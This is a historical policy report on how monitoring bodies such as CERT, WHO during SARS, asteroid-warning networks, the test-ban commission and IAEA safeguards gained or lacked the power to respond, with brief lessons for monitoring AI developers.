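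Lack of standing became a practical problem when the Americans needed to operate on foreign territory. Many governments agreed to host equipment, but Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System* describes plans to run refrigerator-sized gas samplers inside American embassies with or without the host's approval. After China's first test in 1964, the United States asked Pakistan for ongoing permission to fly sampling missions from its air bases. President Ayub Khan refused, telling a CIA official, "We cannot afford to make any more enemies."

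## How have other fields started monitoring before the law caught up?

The US Air Force began looking for Soviet bomb tests with an order from the Army's chief of staff and very little money. Computer scientists, doctors and astronomers have since started watching for other dangers without an order. A commission in Vienna has spent thirty years detecting nuclear explosions for a treaty that has not come into force. All of them became good at detecting the dangers they watched for, but few gained any power to make others respond.

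### The Morris worm

In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped run the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, found a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts. He traced it to an intruder who was using the laboratory's machines to break into American military computers. Stoll told the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Air Force, but for months none of them would take charge of the case. He published the story in May 1988, but computer users still had nowhere to report break-ins.

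On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads by itself, on the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly used by researchers. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains how the worm got in. A common mail program had a testing feature that let a distant computer send it commands, and the worm used this to make the machine accept a copy. It also exploited a flaw in a directory program, guessed weak passwords, and moved between machines whose owners had set them to trust one another. It destroyed no files, but it copied itself so often that infected computers became extremely slow.

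Newspapers reported that the 1988 Morris worm had infected 6,000 machines. That figure apparently came from an estimate that it had infected a tenth of MIT's computers, which somebody then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated 1,000 to 3,000. There was no official count, partly because no organisation had the job of making one.

Nobody ran the internet as a whole, and its 500 or so networks were each managed separately. People who found the worm didn't know whom to tell. Many unplugged their machines, which stopped the infection but cut them off from the fixes others were sending over the network. Programmers at Berkeley had posted fixes for both flaws by late the next day, and by Friday evening university experts had cleared the worm from most sites, with little help from the government.

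Two officials at DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had paid for the original network, had spent those days passing information between Berkeley and MIT. According to Communications of the ACM, they afterwards wrote to the head of DARPA proposing a permanent team, staffed around the clock. On 14 November, according to Claims Journal (2015), DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to put the team there. They called it the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT.

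DARPA needed no new law to create the team because it already funded the institute that housed CERT. DARPA (1988) announced the team in December, offering the service only to research users and describing it as a prototype for other communities. CERT had a core of five people and more than 100 specialists on call. It could recommend action but had no authority over anyone.

This limit soon mattered. In November and December 1988, intruders entered several sites through a flaw in a file-transfer program that Berkeley had already repaired in October. The research company Mitre had installed the repair on many of its computers but not on the one the intruders broke into. Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, was still waiting for a supplier to produce one. CERT could not have forced the supplier or Mitre to act faster.

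Some security researchers later decided that CERT was also too discreet. It kept flaws confidential until manufacturers had fixed them, which critics said let manufacturers take their time. In 1993 one of these critics, Scott Chasin, started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could publish a flaw. CERT argued that early publication helps attackers. The 1988 break-ins support this, since a public repair also shows where the flaw is. But in 2000 CERT partly accepted the criticism and set a 45-day deadline, after which it would normally publish a flaw whether or not a repair existed.

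In 1989, GAO thought voluntary response teams would not be enough and asked the president's science adviser to create a body to set security policy for the whole internet. In 2002, fourteen years after the worm, a law required the federal government to run an incident centre for its own agencies. Later laws let the Department of Homeland Security order those agencies to fix flaws, and a 2022 law provided for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks. CERT stayed at the university as an adviser.

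### SARS

Ignoring CERT's advice mainly put the user's own machines at risk, but a WHO warning could empty a city's hotels. WHO issued several in 2003 about SARS, a disease the International Health Regulations did not cover. These regulations were the only binding international law on infectious disease. ASIL's *SARS and International Law* explains that since the end of smallpox they had applied only to cholera, plague and yellow fever, so states had no legal duty to report a new disease.

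WHO had already begun to work around this. From 1997 it used a Canadian search engine that scanned news reports for rumours of disease, and in 2001 its member states approved its use of unofficial sources. The software picked up some of the earliest signs of the outbreak of SARS, a severe pneumonia, in Guangdong province, where the first known case had occurred in November 2002. China's health ministry reported 305 cases to WHO on 11 February 2003.

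Carlo Urbani, a WHO epidemiologist in Hanoi, raised the alarm on 28 February, when he notified the regional office about strange pneumonia cases at a private hospital in the city. He caught the disease and died a month later. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and a stronger one on 15 March, after learning that a sick doctor from Singapore was on a flight from New York. WHO had him taken off at Frankfurt. David Heymann, who led WHO's work on infectious diseases, later said that WHO had not had time to consult all its member governments or its own advisory bodies. In April WHO advised people to postpone all but essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and then to Beijing, Shanxi and Toronto.

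WHO officials said the health regulations gave them authority to issue global alerts because SARS was spreading internationally. David Fidler, a law professor, disagreed. In *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control* (2003), he found no express basis for global alerts in either the regulations or WHO's constitution.

The March alert probably saved many lives. WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) reported that afterwards every country with imported cases, apart from provinces in China, either prevented further spread or kept it very small. WHO was judging its own work, and it acknowledged that some countries were already well prepared. But hospital staff in newly affected countries told WHO that the warning was one reason they isolated patients quickly.

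Critics cite the case of Toronto. Ontario's SARS Commission found that WHO's travel advisory of 23 April surprised Canadian officials when doctors thought the outbreak was abating. Toronto lost an estimated $950 million. WHO had based the decision on the number of cases, their export to other countries and spread in the community, but nobody had tested whether these were good reasons to warn travellers away. WHO officials replied that hospitals could not trace some cases to a known contact and that infected people were still leaving the country. The commission partly blamed Ontario and the federal government, whose poor communication had left WHO with late and incomplete data.

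In *Was WHO SARS-related Travel Advisory for Toronto Ethical?*, Paquin argues that the advisory was unfair, because WHO gave the city no chance to state its case, and badly aimed, because only one of the six people thought to have carried SARS out of Canada was a visitor going home. Discouraging visitors therefore did little about the risk, and a warning to people who had been exposed would have cost far less. Guénaël Rodier of WHO, whom Paquin quotes, answered that WHO had a duty to do everything possible against a severe disease with no reliable test or effective treatment. That is a good defence of the March alert, when speed mattered most, but a weaker one of the Toronto advisory, because a phone call to the city the day before would hardly have delayed anything.

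Canadian officials united against the advisory, flew to Geneva and got it withdrawn within a week. They then celebrated, and many people relaxed their precautions. One expert told the commission that nobody had asked how they knew the outbreak was over. SARS was still spreading at North York General Hospital, and a second outbreak became public less than a month later.

In May 2003 WHO's member states asked its director-general to keep using unofficial reports and to issue alerts when necessary, after informing the government concerned and using criteria developed jointly with them. Fidler points out that this resolution was not binding, but that even Canada had objected only to the Toronto advisory, not to WHO's right to issue alerts. A full revision of the regulations, in preparation since 1995, followed in May 2005 and took effect in 2007. States must now tell WHO within 24 hours of assessing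 that an event could become an international emergency. WHO can ask a state to verify an unofficial report, and its director-general can declare an emergency even if the affected state objects.

WHO still cannot enter a country without permission. An early draft of the 2003 resolution would have let it investigate after only informing the government, but member states adopted wording that required collaboration. WHO (2023) counted 4,861 events that states reported between 2007 and 2022, seven of which became declared emergencies. Its advice in an emergency is not binding. Some states proposed amendments that might have made its recommendations compulsory, but a review committee advised against this, according to PAHO (2023), WHO's office for the Americas. The committee thought the recommendations might work better if states remained free to refuse them.

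### Asteroids

For most of the twentieth century, only a few astronomers took an interest in whether an asteroid might hit the Earth. Eleanor Helin and Eugene Shoemaker began a systematic photographic search from Palomar Mountain in California in 1973, and others followed with better cameras. Amateurs helped by tracking the objects the surveys found. The astronomers who ran the surveys had no authority beyond that of researchers with telescope time and grants.

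In 1994, fragments of a comet discovered by Shoemaker, his wife Carolyn and the amateur David Levy struck Jupiter, and Congress took more interest. In 1998, at its urging, NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years. Leaving the task to individuals was risky. That March, an astronomer at the office that collects asteroid observations had announced that a large asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and a day later colleagues found old photographs that ruled it out. Astronomers then agreed to check one another's calculations before making such announcements.

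In 2005 Congress extended the search, requiring NASA to find 90% of objects over 140 metres by 2020, but the agency fell far behind. Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014) reported that NASA had found 95% of those over a kilometre but only about a tenth of those over 140 metres. NASA's inspector general blamed poor organisation as well as a lack of staff, describing one executive managing a "loosely structured conglomerate" of research (International Business Times, *NASA Inspector General Slams Near-Earth Object Program*). About $1 million of the programme's $40 million a year went towards working out how to deflect an asteroid or evacuate people (AFP, 2014). The surveys let NASA show steady progress in finding asteroids while hardly anyone worked on how to respond to one.

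In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured some 1,500 people. No telescope had detected it beforehand. That year a United Nations committee endorsed two voluntary groups, which started work in 2013 and 2014. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and the centres that calculate orbits, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings space agencies together to plan how to respond to an asteroid threat. In January 2016 NASA created a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which also coordinates IAWN.

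Nine years later an asteroid tested the arrangement. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile spotted 2024 YR4, which was about 60 metres wide, and calculations soon showed a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Astronomers can only narrow an asteroid's future position to a long, thin region. New observations shrink the region, and while the Earth remains inside it, the Earth takes up a larger share of it. The probability of impact therefore tends to rise, then falls sharply once the region no longer includes the Earth.

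The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1%, the agreed threshold for a warning, in late January 2025. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance at 1.3% and said it could reach a couple of tens of percent but would more likely fall. The UN's space office sent the notice to all member states, the first time it had done so, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Six days later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave it as 0.004%.

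In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA's planetary defence office, Borzych (2025) judged the episode a success but noted how thin the organisation was. Wildfires in January closed NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory near Los Angeles and forced most of its orbit analysts to evacuate. One of them, Davide Farnocchia, continued the calculations from Idaho. Radar might have settled the orbit in the first days, but its operators learned of the object too late.

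The planning group accomplished less. The asteroid met the group's criteria for starting work, an impact probability above 1% and a size above 50 metres, but SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* records that members thought it too early to act. Waiting was reasonable, since a few more months of observation would cause little delay. The delay would have mattered more if the danger had persisted. NASA engineers calculated that a reconnaissance spacecraft leaving in December 2025 could reach the asteroid in early 2027, but that nobody could currently prepare a mission that fast. NASA shifted a small asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, but it had years to prepare.

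After asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer threatened the Earth, its chance of hitting the Moon rose to 4.3%. Neither the warning network nor NASA's office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts. Astronomers tracked the asteroid with the Webb space telescope anyway, and de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) ruled out a lunar impact in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*. As in 1973, scientists' curiosity led them to fill a gap in official mandates.

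### Nuclear tests

In 1954, after fallout from an American nuclear test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for testing to stop. In 1958, scientists from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and outlined a worldwide network of about 170 land stations to detect tests. Their governments could not agree on inspections, and the 1963 test ban treaty left underground tests legal.

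From 1976, a group of experts attached to the disarmament talks in Geneva worked out how countries could share earthquake data, and ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When negotiators finally agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they already had a tested design for monitoring it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In November 1996 the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to build the treaty's monitoring network and run it provisionally until the treaty takes effect. The commission's authority rests on that decision, its members' dues and its agreements with the countries that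 host stations.

The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and most now work. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, other sensors pick up very low-pitched sound in the air, and filters collect radioactive particles and gases. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake mostly makes it slip sideways, so they produce different mixtures of waves. As in 1949, only radioactive traces can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The most useful is xenon, a gas that barely reacts with rock and can leak out through cracks.

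North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, when the network was little more than half built. More than 20 seismic stations detected the blast, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada found radioactive xenon that matched it. The network has recorded all five North Korean tests since, but it does not always find radioactive evidence. It found none in 2009, and in 2013 xenon did not reach a station in Japan until 55 days after the test.

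The commission sends its data to all signatories but leaves them to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The commission cannot inspect the site until the treaty is in force. The UN Security Council, which has its own powers under the UN Charter, imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after the 2006 test, before the xenon was detected in Canada.

Countries can also stop cooperating. After an explosion at a Russian missile range in August 2019 released radiation, several Russian stations stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending it was voluntary. The commission could only ask for the stations to resume, and some later did.

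In the United States, the main complaint has been overreach. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and when the Obama administration sought a Security Council resolution supporting it in 2016, a group of Republican senators accused the administration of bypassing the Senate and threatened the commission's funding. The administration replied that the resolution created no new legal obligation, and the Council adopted it. Politics is a more likely cause of the delay in ratification than the commission's success, which might have made ratification seem less urgent because governments get the data without accepting inspections. The Senate rejected the treaty when the monitoring network barely existed, partly because opponents said nobody could detect cheating, and twenty years of detections have not led to another vote.

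### Who gained the power to respond?

| | Computer security | Disease | Asteroids | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who worried first | Clifford Stoll, 1986 | Carlo Urbani, February 2003 | A few astronomers, by 1973 | Nehru, 1954; scientists in Geneva, 1958 |
| Who began to act | DARPA, 12 days after the worm | WHO, two weeks after Urbani's warning | Observatories, then NASA | Expert group, then the preparatory commission |
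| On what authority | DARPA's own budget | Health rules that did not cover SARS | Research grants | A decision by the treaty's signatories |
| What went wrong | Nobody had to install repairs | Toronto had no hearing and later relaxed too soon | Few staff and little work on a response | Russian stations stopped sending data |
| Years until a formal mandate | 14, for federal agencies only | 2, and 4 until it took effect | 25, for finding large asteroids | None after 30 |
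| Powers to respond | Orders to federal agencies | Emergency declarations and non-binding advice | None | None until the treaty is in force |

None of these monitors can stop the danger it watches for. WHO came closest to a complete mandate, because its members accepted a duty to report and let it declare an emergency over a government's objection. In computer security, the US government has stronger powers than WHO but over fewer people, since it can give orders to its own agencies but not to most of the internet. The asteroid network and the test-ban commission are responsible only for detection.

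WHO's speed would be hard to repeat. SARS did economic damage within months that early estimates put at $30 billion in the Far East alone, and officials had already been drafting new rules for eight years. The rules also mainly required governments to share information. If WHO had insisted on the right to enter countries uninvited, it might well have waited as long as the test-ban commission has.

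Monitors are most open to the charge of overreach when their warnings do harm. IAWN's announcement of a 1.3% chance of an asteroid impact in 2032 did little harm, and IAWN had agreed on its threshold for issuing warnings years earlier, before anyone knew which asteroid would cross it. WHO invented its criteria for travel advisories during the outbreak and applied them without hearing from Toronto. The 2003 resolution addressed both faults. Even without a treaty, a monitor can set its criteria in advance and hear from the places its warnings would affect.

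Lacking a mandate matters most when the party being monitored can refuse to cooperate. Astronomers needed money to track asteroids, but not permission. Chinese officials did not openly report the first SARS cases, and Russia could switch off its monitoring stations. An AI company can withhold information too, as could a state that builds advanced AI, so both are harder to monitor informally than asteroids.

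## How do nuclear inspectors detect diversion, and how did their mandate grow?

A government secretly building an atomic bomb has strong reason to keep monitors out. American officials were thinking about this in early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, and their first plan relied on inspectors as little as possible.

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on the control of atomic energy, advised by a panel under David Lilienthal. Oppenheimer supplied many of the panel's ideas. In March 1946 the panel argued that inspectors could not keep countries honest if each ran its own plants, because the same plants can make fuel for power stations or explosive for bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. A country that built its own enrichment plant would then be in violation whatever the plant was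 for, so nobody would have to judge its purpose.

Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June, adding penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before they discussed control. The United States would not give up its bombs until it had seen the controls work, and the Soviet Union would not open its territory while only the United States had bombs. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. Countries then built their own plants, so somebody had to check what they did with them.

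### Inspection by invitation

In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Thomas and White (2026), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards to Prevent Clandestine Nuclear Weaponization*, trace the IAEA to this speech. The agency's Statute took effect in July 1957. It requires the IAEA to ensure that nobody uses its help "to further any military purpose", and allows it to inspect other nuclear activities if the countries concerned ask. No state had to accept inspection merely because it joined.

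The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms (2022) lists the small steps in which the agency wrote its inspection rules. The 1961 rules covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, while a large modern power reactor produces about 3,000. The agency added larger reactors in 1964, plants that extract plutonium from used fuel in 1966, and fuel factories in 1968. Even then, the rules bound a state only once it accepted them in an agreement, and each agreement covered particular items, such as one reactor and its fuel. A country could therefore buy an inspected reactor from abroad and build an uninspected one beside it.

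The wording of these agreements also left a loophole. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s in return for a promise of peaceful use, and called the test a peaceful explosion. Since 1975 the agency's agreements on particular items have explicitly prohibited all nuclear explosives, so a state can't get around them by denying a military purpose.

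### All the material in a country

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, went much further. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the countries with weapons promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

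The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that exploded a bomb before 1967, and does not require them to accept inspection. Other countries complained that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, and the five have since volunteered some or all of their civilian facilities, from which the agency chooses a few to inspect. Inspectors therefore have the least access to the countries with the most bombs, probably because those countries would not have backed the treaty otherwise.

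In April 1971 the agency's Board of Governors, a group of member states, approved the model for the new agreements. It is known as INFCIRC/153, after its number in the agency's circulars. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement of this type, the agency has both the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. Whereas in 1957 the agency could wait for an invitation, it now had a duty to apply safeguards, though only in states that had signed.

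Inspectors try to detect diversion, the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use, early enough for governments to respond. They have no means of preventing it. They also don't have to show that the missing material went into a weapon, since the model agreement covers diversion "for purposes unknown". An IAEA booklet from the 1980s described safeguards as a warning system and a deterrent, but added that deterrence mattered "in very few cases, if any, in reality", because states had signed their agreements willingly. At the time, the agency thought safeguards were mainly useful for reassuring neighbouring states, whose distrust might lead them to want a bomb.

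### How much, and how soon

To plan inspections, the agency had to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it must notice. Its threshold, called a significant quantity, is the approximate amount with which it cannot rule out someone making one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most easily. These figures are larger than the amount in a finished bomb because they allow for material lost in conversion and machining. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

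The deadline depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency is deliberately pessimistic in assuming that the state already has every plant it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb.

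| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

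Used fuel gets a longer deadline because it is so radioactive that a state must process it behind heavy shielding to get the plutonium out. Low-enriched uranium does too, because it must go through an enrichment plant before it can be used in a weapon. An earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary gives these deadlines as goals for states where the agency has not ruled out hidden activity. Where it has ruled this out, it can accept longer intervals between checks.

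Both sets of numbers have critics. The US government has said that 4 kg of plutonium, half the agency's figure, could in principle be enough for a bomb. The one-month goal is also hard to defend for plutonium metal, because the agency itself estimates that a state could finish making the bomb parts about three weeks before the month is up. Shorter deadlines would cost more because inspectors would have to visit more often. The choice of numbers matters little at most power stations, where the fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, but it matters a great deal at plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid.

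### Counting the material

Safeguards start with what the state reports. It sends the agency the design of each nuclear facility, an inventory of its material, and a notice of every later change. The agency divides a facility into material balance areas, zones where operators measure everything that enters and leaves. At least once a year, as a rule, the operator measures everything inside, and the accounts should then balance:

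Material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

Inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports and check them against the material itself. They count and weigh items, measure radiation to confirm that a container's contents match its label, and send small samples to laboratories. When material comes in separate pieces, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be zero, and any discrepancy needs an explanation. For powders and liquids, the difference is almost never zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to the inside of the pipes.

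The agency's glossary lists several methods a state could use to conceal diversion from these checks. The state could falsify records, replace fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Radiation measurements are meant to detect the dummies. Inspectors can detect borrowing by visiting both plants at once, or by sealing the stores at one before visiting the other.

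Inspectors use seals and cameras, together known as containment and surveillance, to check for changes between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or a door since the last visit, but it doesn't lock it. The agency's traditional metal seal has random scratches on its inner surface, which staff photograph before use and compare when they get the seal back, so a forger would have to reproduce the scratches. Cameras in places such as fuel ponds take pictures at intervals and store them in a tamper-resistant case. If the seals are intact and the pictures show nothing unusual, inspectors can trust the last measurement instead of repeating it.

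### A plant with eight tonnes of plutonium

Accounting for nuclear material works badly at the plants where diversion would matter most. Japan built its Rokkasho plant to separate roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. The agency's standard for this kind of plant, set in the 1970s from operating experience, is a measurement uncertainty of 1%. At Rokkasho, that is about 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

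The accounts can reveal only losses much larger than their 80 kg uncertainty. Measurement errors scatter around the true value in a bell curve, so an alarm set at 80 kg would go off in about one out of six years without diversion. To limit false alarms to 5% of such years, the agency has to set the alarm at 1.645 times the uncertainty, or about 132 kg. But the alarm would miss a real loss of 132 kg half the time, since the errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For inspectors to detect a loss 95% of the time, it has to be another 1.645 uncertainties larger, for a total of about 3.3 uncertainties. That is roughly 260 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs. If the state took 8 kg over the year, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if it had taken nothing.

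In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew attention to the weakness of safeguards at plutonium plants, in a paper that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls "seminal". An accident showed the problem in practice in 2005, when operators at the THORP plant at Sellafield in England found that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities. The leak had probably lasted about eight months while the plant kept running. Nobody had stolen anything, and the concrete cell around the pipe had caught the liquid.

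One remedy is to balance the accounts more often. The plant handles about 670 kg a month, so a monthly balance has an uncertainty of less than 7 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect falls to about 22 kg. Weekly balances would bring that down to about 5 kg, less than one significant quantity. Frequent balances also help to meet the one-month goal, because an annual balance could reveal a theft long after the bomb was finished. The gain is smaller in practice. Operators cannot stop and empty the plant every week, so they estimate the plutonium in the pipes and tanks while it is running, which adds another error. Some errors also repeat from month to month. If a scale reads 1% too high all year, a state that took 700 g a month could still hide the loss behind that error.

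So inspectors also watch the exits. A plutonium plant handles its material inside thick-walled cells with few openings, where inspectors can put cameras and radiation detectors. They can also seal the stores and check during construction that the building has no extra pipes. To remove 8 kg unnoticed, the state would then have to get the plutonium past the detectors and also hide the loss in the accounts. The agency can calculate the chance that a balance will reveal a loss, but it is much harder to calculate the chance that someone has thought of a route the cameras don't cover.

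### What Iraq did not declare

Counting declared material did not reveal what Iraq was doing. Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement dated from 1972. Inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, counted the reactor fuel and found it all there.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to end all work on nuclear weapons and sent IAEA inspectors with far wider powers than any safeguards agreement gave them. In June, one team photographed trucks leaving a military site near Falluja with huge pieces of equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The trucks were carrying parts of calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War and then mostly abandoned the method as too wasteful, so few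 people thought a modern bomb programme would use it. Thousands of Iraqis had worked on the programme, some of them at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine reason to enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

The inspectors' reports from before the war had accurately shown that the declared material was where it should have been. But a system built to check declarations cannot find undeclared programmes, and a government that wants a bomb would rather hide a second programme than divert material from the one under inspection.

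Iraq also nearly diverted material from its declared programme. In 1995, after the former head of its weapons programmes defected, it admitted that it had begun a crash effort to build a bomb soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990. Engineers were to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting and finish a bomb within months. American bombing in January 1991 stopped the work. I doubt Iraq could have succeeded, since it had not finished designing the bomb, but the plan relied on the gap between inspections, the weakness that the timeliness goals were supposed to cover.

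How much of this failure lay in the law is debatable. Comprehensive agreements had always applied to all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, including anything it failed to report, and they let the agency request special inspections at other places. The agency had never used this right at an undeclared site. Its members had grown used to routine visits at agreed points, which industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan had insisted on in 1971 to protect their commercial secrets. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections, but the right was of little use without information to show inspectors which sites were suspicious.

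### New information and the Additional Protocol

Most of the reforms after 1991 were meant to give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about states' nuclear activities. Before then, a state might have been building a facility for years before it told the agency, because it only had to send preliminary details 180 days before nuclear material arrived. From 1992 the agency asked for the design as soon as a government decided to build. In 1993 it invited states to voluntarily report additional imports and exports. It also started accepting tips from governments about each other.

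That year the agency also started a reform project called Programme 93+2, which sorted possible measures into those it could take under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority. Environmental sampling belonged mostly to the first group. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium shed microscopic particles, which settle on walls and equipment and survive ordinary cleaning. An inspector wipes a surface with cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 and fuel for most power stations is 3–5%, so one particle at 60% shows that someone enriched uranium well beyond what a power station needs, either at that site or at a place its equipment came from. Inspectors usually have to investigate further to find out which.

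The measures that needed new authority went into the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. The description must include research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit these places to check that nothing is missing from the description, a right called complementary access. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, they can get in within 24 hours, or in some cases two, and they used this right 183 times that year.

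Thomas and White credit the protocol with helping to reveal undeclared work in Egypt, South Korea and Iran. The South Korean case shows that the protocol can lead a government to report such work itself. In 2004, months after its protocol took effect, the government reported that scientists at a state laboratory had used lasers to enrich uranium four years earlier, though only a fraction of a gram. Under the old rules, the government might never have investigated.

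Each state still decides whether to sign the protocol, and signing it does not let inspectors search wherever they like. Inspectors also cannot punish a state that refuses them entry, as North Korea, Iran and Syria have each done.

### A conclusion for each state

Until the 1990s, the IAEA mostly judged whether the material at each facility was accounted for, but it now tries to assess the country as a whole. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026), analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including satellite images, trade data and published research. Software searches the web for items with nuclear keywords and updates a database twice a day. Each analyst covers a few countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day discarding irrelevant items and correcting the labels.

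A state with a protocol has to declare every building on its nuclear sites, so the agency can ask about a new building that appears in a satellite image but not in the declaration. It can also ask about a scientific paper on laser enrichment from a country that has declared no such research. None of these clues proves much alone, but they help inspectors decide where to take samples with their cotton cloths.

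The agency then draws one of several conclusions about the state. The strongest, which it calls the broader conclusion, is that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. To qualify, the state must have both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and analysts must have found no sign of diversion, of undeclared processing at known sites, or of hidden material or activities anywhere in the country. Without a protocol, the agency will conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful use, which it could also have concluded about Iraq in 1990.

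In 2025 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states. Most of the figures below come from *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an account of the agency's report for that year by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad.

| States | Number | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
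| Comprehensive agreement, no protocol | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption | 11 | None |
| Iran | 1 | None on material declared at several facilities |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful use |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at the selected facilities remained in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

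The exemption that 11 states still have is called a small quantities protocol. It dates from the 1970s, when it seemed pointless to send inspectors to countries with almost no nuclear material. In its original form, it suspends most of the agency's rights, including the right to inspect, so a state could use it to start a programme that inspectors had no right to visit. The Board recognised this weakness in 2005, but each state has to agree separately to change its protocol, and twenty years later the agency is still asking states to do so. Saudi Arabia gave up its exemption only in 2024, according to the IAEA's summary for that year.

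Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* explains that the United Arab Emirates has received the broader conclusion four years running and therefore qualifies for integrated safeguards, a combination of checks that usually means fewer routine inspections. This saves the agency money but relies heavily on the judgment that nothing is hidden. The war in Ukraine shows how a state can lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. In the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the European Union regretted that the agency had again withheld it from Ukraine because inspectors could not reach some of the material Ukraine had declared.

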